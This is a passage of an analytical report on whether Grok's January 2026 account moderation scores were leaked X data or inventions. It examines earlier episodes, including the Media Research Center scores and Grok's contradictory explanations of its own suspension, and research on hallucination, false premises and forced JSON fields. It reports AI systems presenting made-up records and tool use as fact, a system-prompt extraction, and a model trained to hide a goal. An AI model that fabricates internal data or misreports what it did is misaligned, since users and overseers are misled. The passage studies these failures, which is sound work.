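Several of Grok's fields correspond to something X does, but their names and structure don't match. None of the five names in code type appears in Roboin Blog's file or in the parts of the code that Bax and Aras describe. The outputs VICE quotes don't contain `RiskyHighVizReply` or `SPAM_HIGH_RECALL`.

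Matching names would have been much better evidence of a leak than matching ideas. An exact internal name is very hard to guess, so if Grok had printed one in January, months before X made it public, the match would have been difficult to explain without a leak.

The lack of a match is weaker evidence. Bax and Aras read only parts of the code, which Bax says is 370,523 lines long. Bax also says a "Grok Bot" wrote the most widely shared summary of it. A programmer could search the whole repository for the five January names in a few minutes. Even if the search found nothing, Grok might have read real data and given it new names, or X might have renamed its fields between January and August.

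X changes this software often. Foreground Digital's list gives "not interested" a weight of −43.2 in August, and Mick found −55.72 in December. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty grew in absolute terms but fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The values used in January are not public.

The published code doesn't always show what is running, either. Mick describes a rule against what X calls "negativity", switched off in the December release, that would cut the scores of some posts by 70% when strangers see them. The live system could also contain an unpublished score for offensive accounts, perhaps in the closed systems that predict rule violations. The August code makes this somewhat less likely, because X said it was releasing the code that affects visibility, and a major account score would be a conspicuous omission.

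Finding such a score would not show that Grok could read it. In August, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said that users could give any language model the published code and their account data and ask what was affecting their posts, Social Media Today reported. Users would have little need to supply the data if Grok could already look up their labels. This is only weak evidence that Grok could not, because Coleman may have wanted people to be free to choose another model.

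## Earlier cases in which Grok described X from the inside

Grok had described X's hidden workings before January 2026. In 2024 a campaign group published scores that the chatbot had given to politicians. In January 2025 users asked it for their "X score", and that August it explained why X had suspended Grok's account. All three cases can be partly checked, because the answers either contain numbers that anyone can recompute or contradict one another.

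### The Media Research Center's scores

The Media Research Center is a conservative American group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and technology companies. In July 2024 it reported that X was boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans. According to the Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* (2024), Senate Democrats averaged 82.4 on a "visibility score" from 0 to 100, and Senate Republicans averaged 66.8. The House averages were 67 for Democrats and 58.6 for Republicans. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, scored highest, at 92. The Center presented these scores as X's own ratings and blamed a "radical remnant" among Musk's staff.

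The numbers came from Grok. The Center explained its method in NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024), a report on Kamala Harris, then vice-president, and three possible Republican candidates for the job. In June 2024 its researchers had asked Grok to score each politician on four metrics:

- mass appeal, meaning the diversity of an account's followers
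- reputation, meaning its supposed reliability
- toxicity, meaning how offensive or harmful its posts are
- follower, meaning how well it keeps its followers

On 1 and 2 July they asked Grok eight times how X weighted the metrics. The answers varied, so they took the averages, which were 38%, 30%, 21% and 11%.

If X had a formula with fixed weights, Grok's eight answers within two days should have agreed, unless an engineer changed the formula in between. By averaging them, the Center's researchers removed the variation, which was the best sign that Grok was making up its answers.

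The overall scores are the Center's own arithmetic, which can be checked. Harris got 85 for mass appeal, 72 for reputation, 25 for toxicity and 90 for follower, with a published total of 79.53. The stated weights come very close to this if toxicity counts against an account, so that her 25 becomes 100 − 25 = 75:

0.38 × 85 + 0.30 × 72 + 0.21 × 75 + 0.11 × 90 = 79.55

The overall score for J.D. Vance, then a senator, is harder to fit to a formula. Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance* gives him 60 for mass appeal, 50 for reputation, 70 for toxicity and 58.125 overall, but omits his follower score. The table shows the follower score he would need under each of four ways of calculating the total, and the total each gives for Harris.

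| Method | Harris's total (published: 79.53) | Follower score Vance would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights, toxicity counts against the account | 79.55 | 127.5, which is impossible |
| Stated weights, toxicity counts in its favour | 69.05 | 51.1 |
| Plain average, toxicity counts against the account | 80.5 | 92.5 |
| Plain average, toxicity counts in its favour | 68 | 52.5 |

None of the methods fits both politicians. The plain averages do not match Harris's total, and they cannot produce Vance's 58.125 from whole-number scores, because the average of four whole numbers always ends in .00, .25, .50 or .75. The published weights work for Vance only if his toxicity score of 70 raised his total. A follower score of 50 would then give him 58.0, and rounding in the weights could account for the remaining 0.125.

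Perhaps the Center subtracted Vance's toxicity from 100 before publishing it. If so, Grok had rated him 30, close to Harris's 25, and the page made him look far more toxic than Grok had. Or the Center may have counted toxicity the wrong way round when it calculated his total. With Harris's formula and a follower score of 50, his total would have been 49.6.

The Center had a better argument than the scores themselves, because it identified the reputation metric as Tweepcred, a real account score in the code Twitter had published in 2023. Grok told the Center's researchers that an account needed a Tweepcred of at least 65 for X to recommend it. Javi Lopez, the founder of an image-generation company, had given the same threshold in an October 2023 post and blamed a shadowban for his own low score.

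But when the Center questioned Grok, Lopez's post had been public for about eight months, and the code had been public for longer. Grok could have gotten both the name and the threshold from public text, so its answer does not independently confirm what Lopez wrote. The rule alone would not have given Grok anyone's score. Tweepcred measures an account's standing in the network of followers, so it could not have supplied the toxicity ratings.

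Musk promised in 2023 that X would delete Tweepcred, not just rename it. The Media Research Center (2025) argued that it still appeared to be active. The Center may well have been right, since X's August 2026 code still contained a flag for high-reputation accounts. That would support the view that X rates accounts, but it wouldn't show that Grok could see the ratings.

In the same 2025 report, the Center repeated its study with news outlets. A script questioned Grok through xAI's service for programmers on three days in September, and the researchers averaged the results. Left-leaning outlets got an average visibility score of 83 and right-leaning ones 72. Six of the right-leaning outlets, among them The Epoch Times and OANN, each scored 60 for reputation. That shared round number would be quite a coincidence if the scores were calculated from networks of followers, but much less surprising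 if a language model was choosing them.

The Center also found that 29% of right-leaning outlets fell below the threshold of 65, compared with 75% a year earlier, and concluded that censorship on X had drastically decreased. But xAI had replaced Grok's underlying model in the meantime, and the new model may simply have given higher scores.

Random numbers would not explain the gap between the parties, which was 15.6 points in the Senate, but evidence in the Center's own report suggests that Grok's sources might. To test Grok for bias, the Center's researchers asked whether Biden's or Trump's choice to chair the Federal Communications Commission was better, and only three of the 19 outlets Grok cited were right-leaning. When they asked whether Trump was a good president, Grok cited 25 outlets, none of them right-leaning. If Grok relies on sources that are more favourable to Democrats, it might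 also give Democrats better scores for reputation and toxicity. The scores would then reflect a bias in Grok that the Center wrongly attributed to X's ranking system.

### The "X score" of January 2025

In January 2025 Musk announced that X would soon change its algorithm to favour informative and entertaining posts over negative ones. The following day, users began asking Grok how X rated them. According to The Week's *Has Elon Musk’s X platform rolled out social credit score*, they asked "What is my X score?" or "What is my reputation score on X?", and Grok gave all of them a score of 38 out of 100.

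A score that is the same for everyone cannot be a rating of individual accounts. Even if one in five accounts on X had a score of 38, the chance that ten randomly chosen users would all get it is about one in ten million. However, The Week did not collect the scores systematically, and people who got 38 may have been more likely to post their score than people who got a different one, because posting it let them join in the joke.

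When users asked for their "social credit score" instead, Grok replied that no such official score existed. It added that people had humorously estimated an informal "X Score" for some users, which suggests it had found posts making those estimates. If Grok also searched X before answering the earlier questions, a few early posts about a score of 38 could have led it to give the same number to everyone who asked later. The Week does not describe any searches, so this is only a possible explanation.

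Musk responded that X had not yet changed the algorithm, and told anyone wondering about their low views to "look in the mirror". The Week took this as confirmation that X had no social credit score. But in the quoted remarks he denied only a recent change, and X could already have been scoring accounts for years. The identical scores are better evidence than either Musk's reply or Grok's denial.

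The objection does not apply to January 2026, when Grok's assessments varied widely from account to account. But in both episodes, the wording of the question affected whether Grok reported a score or denied having one.

### Grok's explanations of its own suspension

X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025 for less than half an hour, according to users cited by Gizmodo (2025). When people asked why, Grok generated conflicting answers. Some attributed the suspension to inappropriate posts, some attributed it to Grok's statements about Gaza, and some were denials that it had happened. Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the Gaza answer, but other outlets reported the same explanation.

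Grok explained its suspension differently in other conversations. In a French reply reported by BOOM, it claimed that users had mass-reported it for quoting American homicide statistics by race. In Portuguese, it suggested bugs or mass reports. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X* quotes one answer that called the screenshot of the suspension a fake, and another that attributed the suspension to responses that people had seen as antisemitic.

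Some of Grok's answers sounded like inside information. Grok told a reporter from the news agency AFP that an update in July had loosened its filters, and that its blunt answers about Gaza had then triggered flags for hate speech. It also said that Musk and xAI were "constantly fiddling with my settings". The agency's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* also describes an exchange after the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt that May. When David Caswell, an AI expert, asked Grok who might have made the change, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, a guess that anyone following the news could have made.

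In another answer, quoted in The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025), Grok first said the reason for its suspension was unclear. It then cited its own earlier answers, in posts that no longer existed, reporting that "Grok itself" had attributed the suspension to its comments on Gaza.

Musk wrote that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason for it. He did not say what the error was, and X published no official explanation, so one of Grok's versions could have been partly true. Musk also had an interest in denying that X had censored its own chatbot. Even without his statement, Grok's answers contradicted each other, so it could not have taken all of them from a record.

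This case is the closest to the January 2026 claim because it also involved X acting against an account. If Grok could look up accounts' moderation records in August 2025, it should have easily found its own suspension. Grok did not give a consistent reason for the suspension, which is fairly good evidence that it had no such access, at least in public replies. But an accidental suspension might have left no stated reason in the record, and xAI could have given Grok more access in the following five months.

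### How often people ask Grok about X

Mei and colleagues give the best estimate of how common such questions are. Between 15 August and 17 November 2025, they collected about 500 public exchanges a day through X's official API, taking more from the hours when people called on Grok most. Two of the researchers read 1,002 of these exchanges with their full threads and identified ten roles that Grok played. A Google language model then assigned one role to each of the 41,735 exchanges in the study. It classified Grok as a "Platform Insider" in about 3% of them, or roughly 1,250.

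Over the study period, Grok posted an average of 8,499 replies an hour in English. If 3% of those replies answered requests for inside information about X or its users, people were making about 43,000 such requests a week.

The researchers checked the model's classifications against their own with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

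A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a test set of 99 exchanges, the kappa between the model and the human coders was 0.76. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, that would mean they gave the same answer in about 81% of cases. The two people who coded the test set had a kappa of 0.72 with each other, so the model did about as well as another human coder would have.

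That result covers all ten roles together, so it is weak evidence about a rare one. A test set of 99 exchanges would contain only about three Platform Insiders. If the model wrongly gave that role to one in 50 of the other exchanges, those errors would account for almost two of the estimated three percentage points. The true share could easily be half or double the estimate.

The role also covers topics other than moderation, including trends on X, requests to find someone's other accounts, and questions from users about who interacts with them most. Mei and colleagues do not separately count questions about moderation, such as when users asked why X was censoring them. Some users asked publicly in order to challenge X over inconsistent enforcement.

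The study did not cover private chats, which produced many of the January outputs. The share in private chats could be higher, because people who suspect a shadowban may prefer to ask in private, or lower, because they may want an audience for the complaint. The detailed sample includes only English exchanges in which Grok replied, and it ends two months before the January claim.

The researchers write that Grok, in roles like this one, provides "information that users are not otherwise privy to", but they did not compare its answers about X with X's records or otherwise test whether they were true. In some of their examples, users asked Grok to make videos, which it could not do in public replies, and it instead described the video it would have made. Grok might offer a similar substitute when asked for a moderation file it cannot open, but an invented file would be harder to recognize as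 a substitute than a written description of a video, because it looks like a real file.

However, Mei and colleagues also saw little flattery from Grok, which often defended its answers when users disagreed. This suggests that Grok doesn't simply confirm whatever people already believe. But Grok may defend a factual claim in an argument and still fill in a field because a user has asked for it.

A larger study, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), cannot confirm the 3% figure because none of its nine categories of request, such as verification and humour, is specifically for questions about X. It analysed 169,137 public requests to Grok from March to May 2025, most of them in languages other than English, and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. The data are a sample and so miss some repeat requests, but if most people do ask only once, few will notice that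 Grok might give them a different score the next time.

### A case in which Grok was right

These earlier cases are good reason to doubt the January scores by default. Grok had repeatedly given users specific information about X's internal workings, and nobody matched its answers to an internal record in any of the three cases. Some answers varied when they should have been constant, and others were reportedly identical when they should have differed.

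Still, three cases are a small and unusual sample. They attracted attention because Grok's answers were startling or contradictory, and a correct answer about X might have gone unnoticed. In the first two, nobody outside X could compare Grok's scores with the company's own data. X and xAI also changed their software over this period. In January 2026, X published the code for a feed ranked by a Grok-family model, which makes some link between the chatbot and X's internal data more plausible than it was in 2024.

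Grok-family models supply X's ranking software with assessments of posts, as *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also found, so there was something for Grok to leak. Grok's earlier made-up claims don't prove that the chatbot never received any of these assessments.

Grok has correctly disclosed internal information at least once. In February 2025, eWeek reported, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. Grok's list included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the order was real. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an employee had added it to the system prompt without approval, and that the company removed it after users pointed it out. Grok therefore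 did not always invent such information, even though it had invented the "X scores" a month earlier.

Grok could repeat the system prompt accurately because the prompt was already in its input. It could have disclosed a moderation record in the same way if xAI had put one in the prompt or given Grok a tool to fetch it. Users could trust the February disclosure because Babuschkin confirmed it, but X never confirmed the January scores.

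## Research on why language models invent internal data

Studies of other chatbots help explain how Grok could have produced a convincing moderation record without reading one. Few of them tested Grok, so they are evidence of how similar models tend to behave, not of what Grok did in January 2026.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training makes some false answers inevitable and that the way models are graded then encourages them. As an example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

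A model first learns to imitate a huge quantity of text. It can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday follows none, so the model has to memorise it. The paper compares giving an answer with an easier task, which is sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and false answers. Leaving out a correction for how well the model's probabilities fit the data, the result is:

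share of false answers ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − (number of valid answers / number of false ones)

Suppose X did give every account a moderation score from 1 to 100, and a model had no information about one account's score. There would be one valid answer and 99 false ones. If the model treated all 100 numbers as equally likely, it would misclassify half of the mixture. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/99, or about 99% false answers, the same rate as picking a number at random. A model given the account's posts could do better by assigning high numbers to abusive accounts. Its answers would look more believable, but they would still be guesses.

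That explains why the answers are wrong, but not why the model answers instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a blind guess at a score from 1 to 100 still earns 0.01 points on average.

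They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the average points for three guesses. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

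| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | t = 50%, penalty 1 | t = 75%, penalty 3 | t = 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.98 | −2.96 | −8.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The way a test is graded can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, on a test of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

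Human ratings can have the same effect as the tests. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

No standard test includes a request for X's moderation scores, so this argument works only if a habit of guessing carries over to new kinds of request. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) offers some support. It tested 17 models on 270 impossible coding requests. The models wrote code with no basis in 54% of cases and refused in only 31%. Models that invented more on these requests also tended to invent more on ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests they could have fulfilled, so caution doesn't explain the refusals.

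### Made-up names and false premises

In January, users asked Grok to fill in a field without first asking whether the field existed. That difference in wording has a large effect on other models' answers. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

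Six fairly small models treated an invented thing as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 3% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 35% when asked what they meant. Models invented more when asked why a term had its name than when asked about dates and places. VICE made up the acronym SAP and then asked what it stood for, which is much like asking why a term has its name.

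Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots decline to answer, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing. Grok could search, but it still filled in VICE's field. A search for the account would have found plenty of material, which may have outweighed the lack of results about the field.

Researchers also read 64 answers in which models had declined and found false statements in 17% of them. A model can correctly deny that something exists but invent the explanation, so Grok's later denials that the field existed could have been correct even if the reasons it gave were false.

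BullshitBench v2, one of two tests from 2026 that included Grok, asks models 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published the results. Three other models judged the answers and found that the models tested clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Grok 4.20, a later version than the one available in January, rejected 56%, or 67% when several copies worked together. Extra reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and it made some models worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives.

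Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of chatbots on the day's news. The researchers put a false detail in each of a set of questions, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. Grok 4 pointed out 59% of the false details, and Gemini 3 Pro 80%. Yet Grok chose the correct answer 70% of the time and Gemini only 55%, because Grok's searches often found the right facts even when it missed the error. Searching would not find an account's moderation score, which isn't public, but it would give Grok accurate information about the account to present alongside an invented score.

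These results suggest that Grok accepts a false premise less often than the 90% assumed in the earlier worked example. If the rate were 44%, the share of nonsense that Grok 4.20 did not clearly reject, VICE's control test would lower the chance that Grok had access from 20% to about 10%, rather than 5%. But the two tests behind these results asked for ordinary answers, whereas VICE asked Grok to fill in a field.

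Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could explain why models answer questions about some names and decline others. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to respond that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates other features that switch this circuit off. The circuit stays on for the invented name Michael Batkin, so Claude declines to answer.

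The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude consistently answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer. Similar errors happen without intervention when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

Something similar may have happened in Grok. Users asked about accounts that were familiar to Grok or whose posts it had just read, and they used familiar words such as "scoring". That familiarity could have switched off a tendency to decline, even though Grok had no information about the scores. This is only an analogy, because Anthropic studied a small Claude model with short prompts, and its method captured only a fraction of the model's calculations.

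### Forms that demand an answer

The request for JSON may have made Grok more likely to invent data. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that had no answer and varied only the answer format. One input showed a post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text, and the model had to describe how people had reacted. It answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers with invented reactions for six of the models.

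| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time the form had required fields. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination, which fits GPT-5.5 very well but not every model. Seven models already invented reactions in more than 90% of their prose answers, so the form could raise their rates only slightly. Claude Haiku invented fewer reactions with the form than without it, because it refused to fill in the form. Usman did not test Grok, which could behave like any of these models.

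Telling models not to guess did not reliably solve the problem. Usman told six models not to infer people's feelings and to say when there was no data, but when fields were required, these instructions made no difference to four of them. An instruction from xAI to be truthful might therefore not have stopped Grok from filling in a form.

The type of field also mattered. In a second experiment, Usman gave models customer-support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 out of 20 trials but never invented a quotation, writing instead that none was available. The mood had to come from a fixed list that offered no way to express uncertainty, while the quotation field accepted any text. When the transcript was available, all four models in this experiment filled in every field correctly.

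Two items in the January claim resemble the mood field. `current_reach_suppression_severity` runs from "None" to "Extreme", and the other item is a score that must be a number from 1 to 100. Neither format has an obvious option for "I can't see this".

However, Usman wrote the whole form in advance, while VICE mentions only one field name in the January prompt. Grok apparently added other fields itself and filled some of them with long passages that had room for a disclaimer. Pressure from the user's form can't explain those fields. Part of the explanation may be that Grok generates text one token at a time. Once it has written `"for_you_push_level":`, the most likely next token is the start of a value, even though nobody asked for that field.

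Anthropic found that when a trick led Claude to begin answering a dangerous request, features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish the sentence before it refused. A JSON record can be much longer than a sentence, so if the same pressure applies, a model might complete every field before it reaches a point where a refusal would fit.

Some developers ask models for values that have no source. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, tells them to fill a missing required field with its stated default or, if there is none, the first value on the permitted list. If that list were "None, Mild, Extreme", an unknown severity would become "None". This keeps software from crashing, but a reader could not tell whether a value came from the image or was filled in by this rule.

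Strict formats may also lower accuracy when a question does have an answer. Usman cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, who found that format restrictions impaired models' reasoning, though later researchers disputed the size of the effect. Either way, it is far smaller than GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%.

The precision of the outputs probably helped persuade people. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". A score of 72 seems more like a measurement than "fairly offensive" does, though a model can produce both from the same few posts. The raters' preference for confident answers is only indirect evidence of this effect, because it concerns tone, not numerical precision.

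### Whether a model can report on itself

Language models often describe their own workings wrongly. This is another reason to give little weight to Grok's claims and denials about its January results. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but one part of the model had actually estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude had presumably learned its explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic. In another test, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

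Models also claim to have looked things up when they haven't. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini models often claimed to "check" a database before judging a statement's truth, although as far as the researchers knew, the models were not using web search. *ToolHACE* (2026), a collection of such errors, has a category called "Missing Tool" for answers that claim an action no available tool could have performed, such as retrieving a live price. If Grok had no tool for accessing moderation records, an answer that claimed to draw on them would belong in this category.

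*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) includes a test similar to the January situation. The user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has only an unrelated one. The model passes if it acknowledges that the tool is missing and fails if it claims to have used it. It also fails if it simply answers the question, because a proper answer would depend on a result it could not have obtained. By that standard, a model would fail if it based a moderation score on a search of public posts, even if the score seemed reasonable.

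Other findings are positive. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and that the models did so better than other models with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give certain factors randomly chosen weights in decisions, and the models could then report those weights accurately.

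In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) tested more directly whether Claude could detect its own internal states. Lindsey recorded the activity that text in capital letters produced in Claude, added it to the model's calculations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed anything. Claude reported an injected thought related to shouting before it had written anything that could have given it a clue. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up other details in their reports.

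Singh and colleagues questioned what such results mean. They added trials in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its internal state. Four freely available models often reported tampering anyway, which suggests that they had detected something unusual without identifying it. In another experiment, simple programs that received only the input matched the models' predictions about their own internal states, so the models didn't need access to those states to make the predictions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives more support to the idea that models can introspect. It identified components inside a model that causally affected whether it reported a change to its internal state and where it located that change.

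*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as mixed. It reports that models often used a hint planted in a question but mentioned it in only a minority of their written reasoning. People also do badly on similar tests. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have caused them.

The positive findings don't make Grok's scores more credible, because they concern a model's own calculations, and even perfect introspection would not reveal what X's records contain. Introspection could, however, let a model detect that it was guessing, which would make a denial like Grok's better evidence. Such denials can also be false. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and the model was reluctant to reveal it when asked, although researchers found signs of the goal inside it. That required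 special training, and there is no evidence that xAI trained Grok to conceal moderation scores.

### Real disclosures

Chatbots sometimes reveal information their makers did not intend to share, as Grok did with part of its system prompt in February 2025. Whether Grok could also have revealed moderation scores depends on where X stored them.

| Where the information is | Can Grok repeat it? | What a leak of moderation scores would require |
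|---|---|---|
| In the current input, such as the system prompt | Yes, often word for word | X's software adds the account's record to the conversation |
| In a source that a tool can reach | Yes, once the tool has fetched it | xAI gives Grok a tool for moderation records |
| In the data used for training | Sometimes, and often inaccurately | xAI trains Grok on the records, which then go out of date |
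| In a database with no connection to Grok | No | Not possible without a new connection |

If a user asks Grok for its system prompt, its most likely response may be a copy of the prompt. Telling Grok to keep the prompt secret only makes copying less likely, because the text is still in the input. A record in a database that Grok is not connected to does not affect its output, however the user words the request.

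VICE received reports from Grok on other people's accounts, including Danny DeVito's. If X had added account data to Grok's input to personalise its answers, Grok would most plausibly have leaked data about the person asking, because X could not put every account's record into every conversation. To report real scores for other accounts, Grok would have had to learn them in training or use a tool that fetched the record of whichever account the user named. No such tool appears in the public descriptions of Grok.

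Grok is even less likely to have learned the scores from its training. Kalai and colleagues show that, before any later correction, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. The scores of millions of accounts would be facts of this kind, and they would change as people kept posting.

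System prompts are also easier to check than scores. Much of a system prompt is the same for many users, so strangers can compare the text Grok gives them in separate conversations. Long matching passages are good but not conclusive evidence of a common source, because both people may have asked leading questions or Grok may have found an earlier version online. The company can also confirm or publish the text. Willison reported that when xAI changed Grok 4's instructions in July 2025, it shared the details on GitHub, so people could compare them with what Grok said about its instructions. An instruction should also have visible effects, which should stop when the company removes it.

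A user can sometimes check a single piece of retrieved data in the same way. Lee asked Grok for the conversation number of Musk's latest post, which other programmers can look up through X's interface for programmers. In January, nobody outside X had a copy of the supposed scores, so a striking score was much harder to disprove than a false quotation from a public post.

### What Grok "has been trained to notice"

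VICE is partly right that even invented outputs show something about Grok's training. But those outputs also reflect the prompt and whatever posts Grok has read, so these three influences have to be separated.

Grok's verdict on a British livestreamer mentioned his daughter's toys, his complaints about the weather and his greeting "Morning peeps", which plainly come from his posts. It described some edgy remarks as "light humor without crossing into harassment or incitement". The judgment that the jokes were harmless came from the model. The terms "harassment" and "incitement" may have come from the prompt, or Grok may have added them because the request was about moderation.

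Grok could have used terms similar to X's policy categories without inside knowledge. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing with the state's attorney general, the public X Rules page links to the company's policies. The report also includes copies of them. Categories such as hateful conduct and violent content are therefore available to anyone, including a company collecting text to train a chatbot, so Grok's use of similar terms is weak evidence of special training.

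An experiment with 50 accounts could separate these influences. The tester would run three prompts on each account: a plain request to describe it, the January prompt, and a version that lists a silly category such as cruelty to houseplants. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Answers that mention antisemitism | Answers that mention cruelty to houseplants |
|---|---|---|
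| Describe this account | 3 | 0 |
| The January prompt | 44 | 0 |
| A moderation prompt that lists cruelty to houseplants | 41 | 47 |

In this example, the 47 mentions of houseplants would show that Grok works through whatever list it receives. "No cruelty to houseplants found" would not be evidence about its training. The low number in the first row would show that Grok doesn't look for antisemitism in every account it describes.

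How to interpret the 44 would depend on the full January prompt. If the prompt named antisemitism, Grok may have just followed it. If it didn't, Grok itself associated moderation with antisemitism, and VICE would have found a real association in the model. The tester could then give the same prompts and posts to other chatbots. If they mentioned antisemitism just as often, the association would probably come from public writing about moderation rather than anything specific to Grok.

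If Grok alone did this, the cause could be its training or its standing instructions, which might mention antisemitism. xAI had reason to add such an instruction after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. If the instructions were the cause, "trained to notice" would be the wrong description, because xAI can change them overnight without any new training. Running the prompts through xAI's API, where Grok's standing instructions differ from those on X, would help distinguish the two causes.
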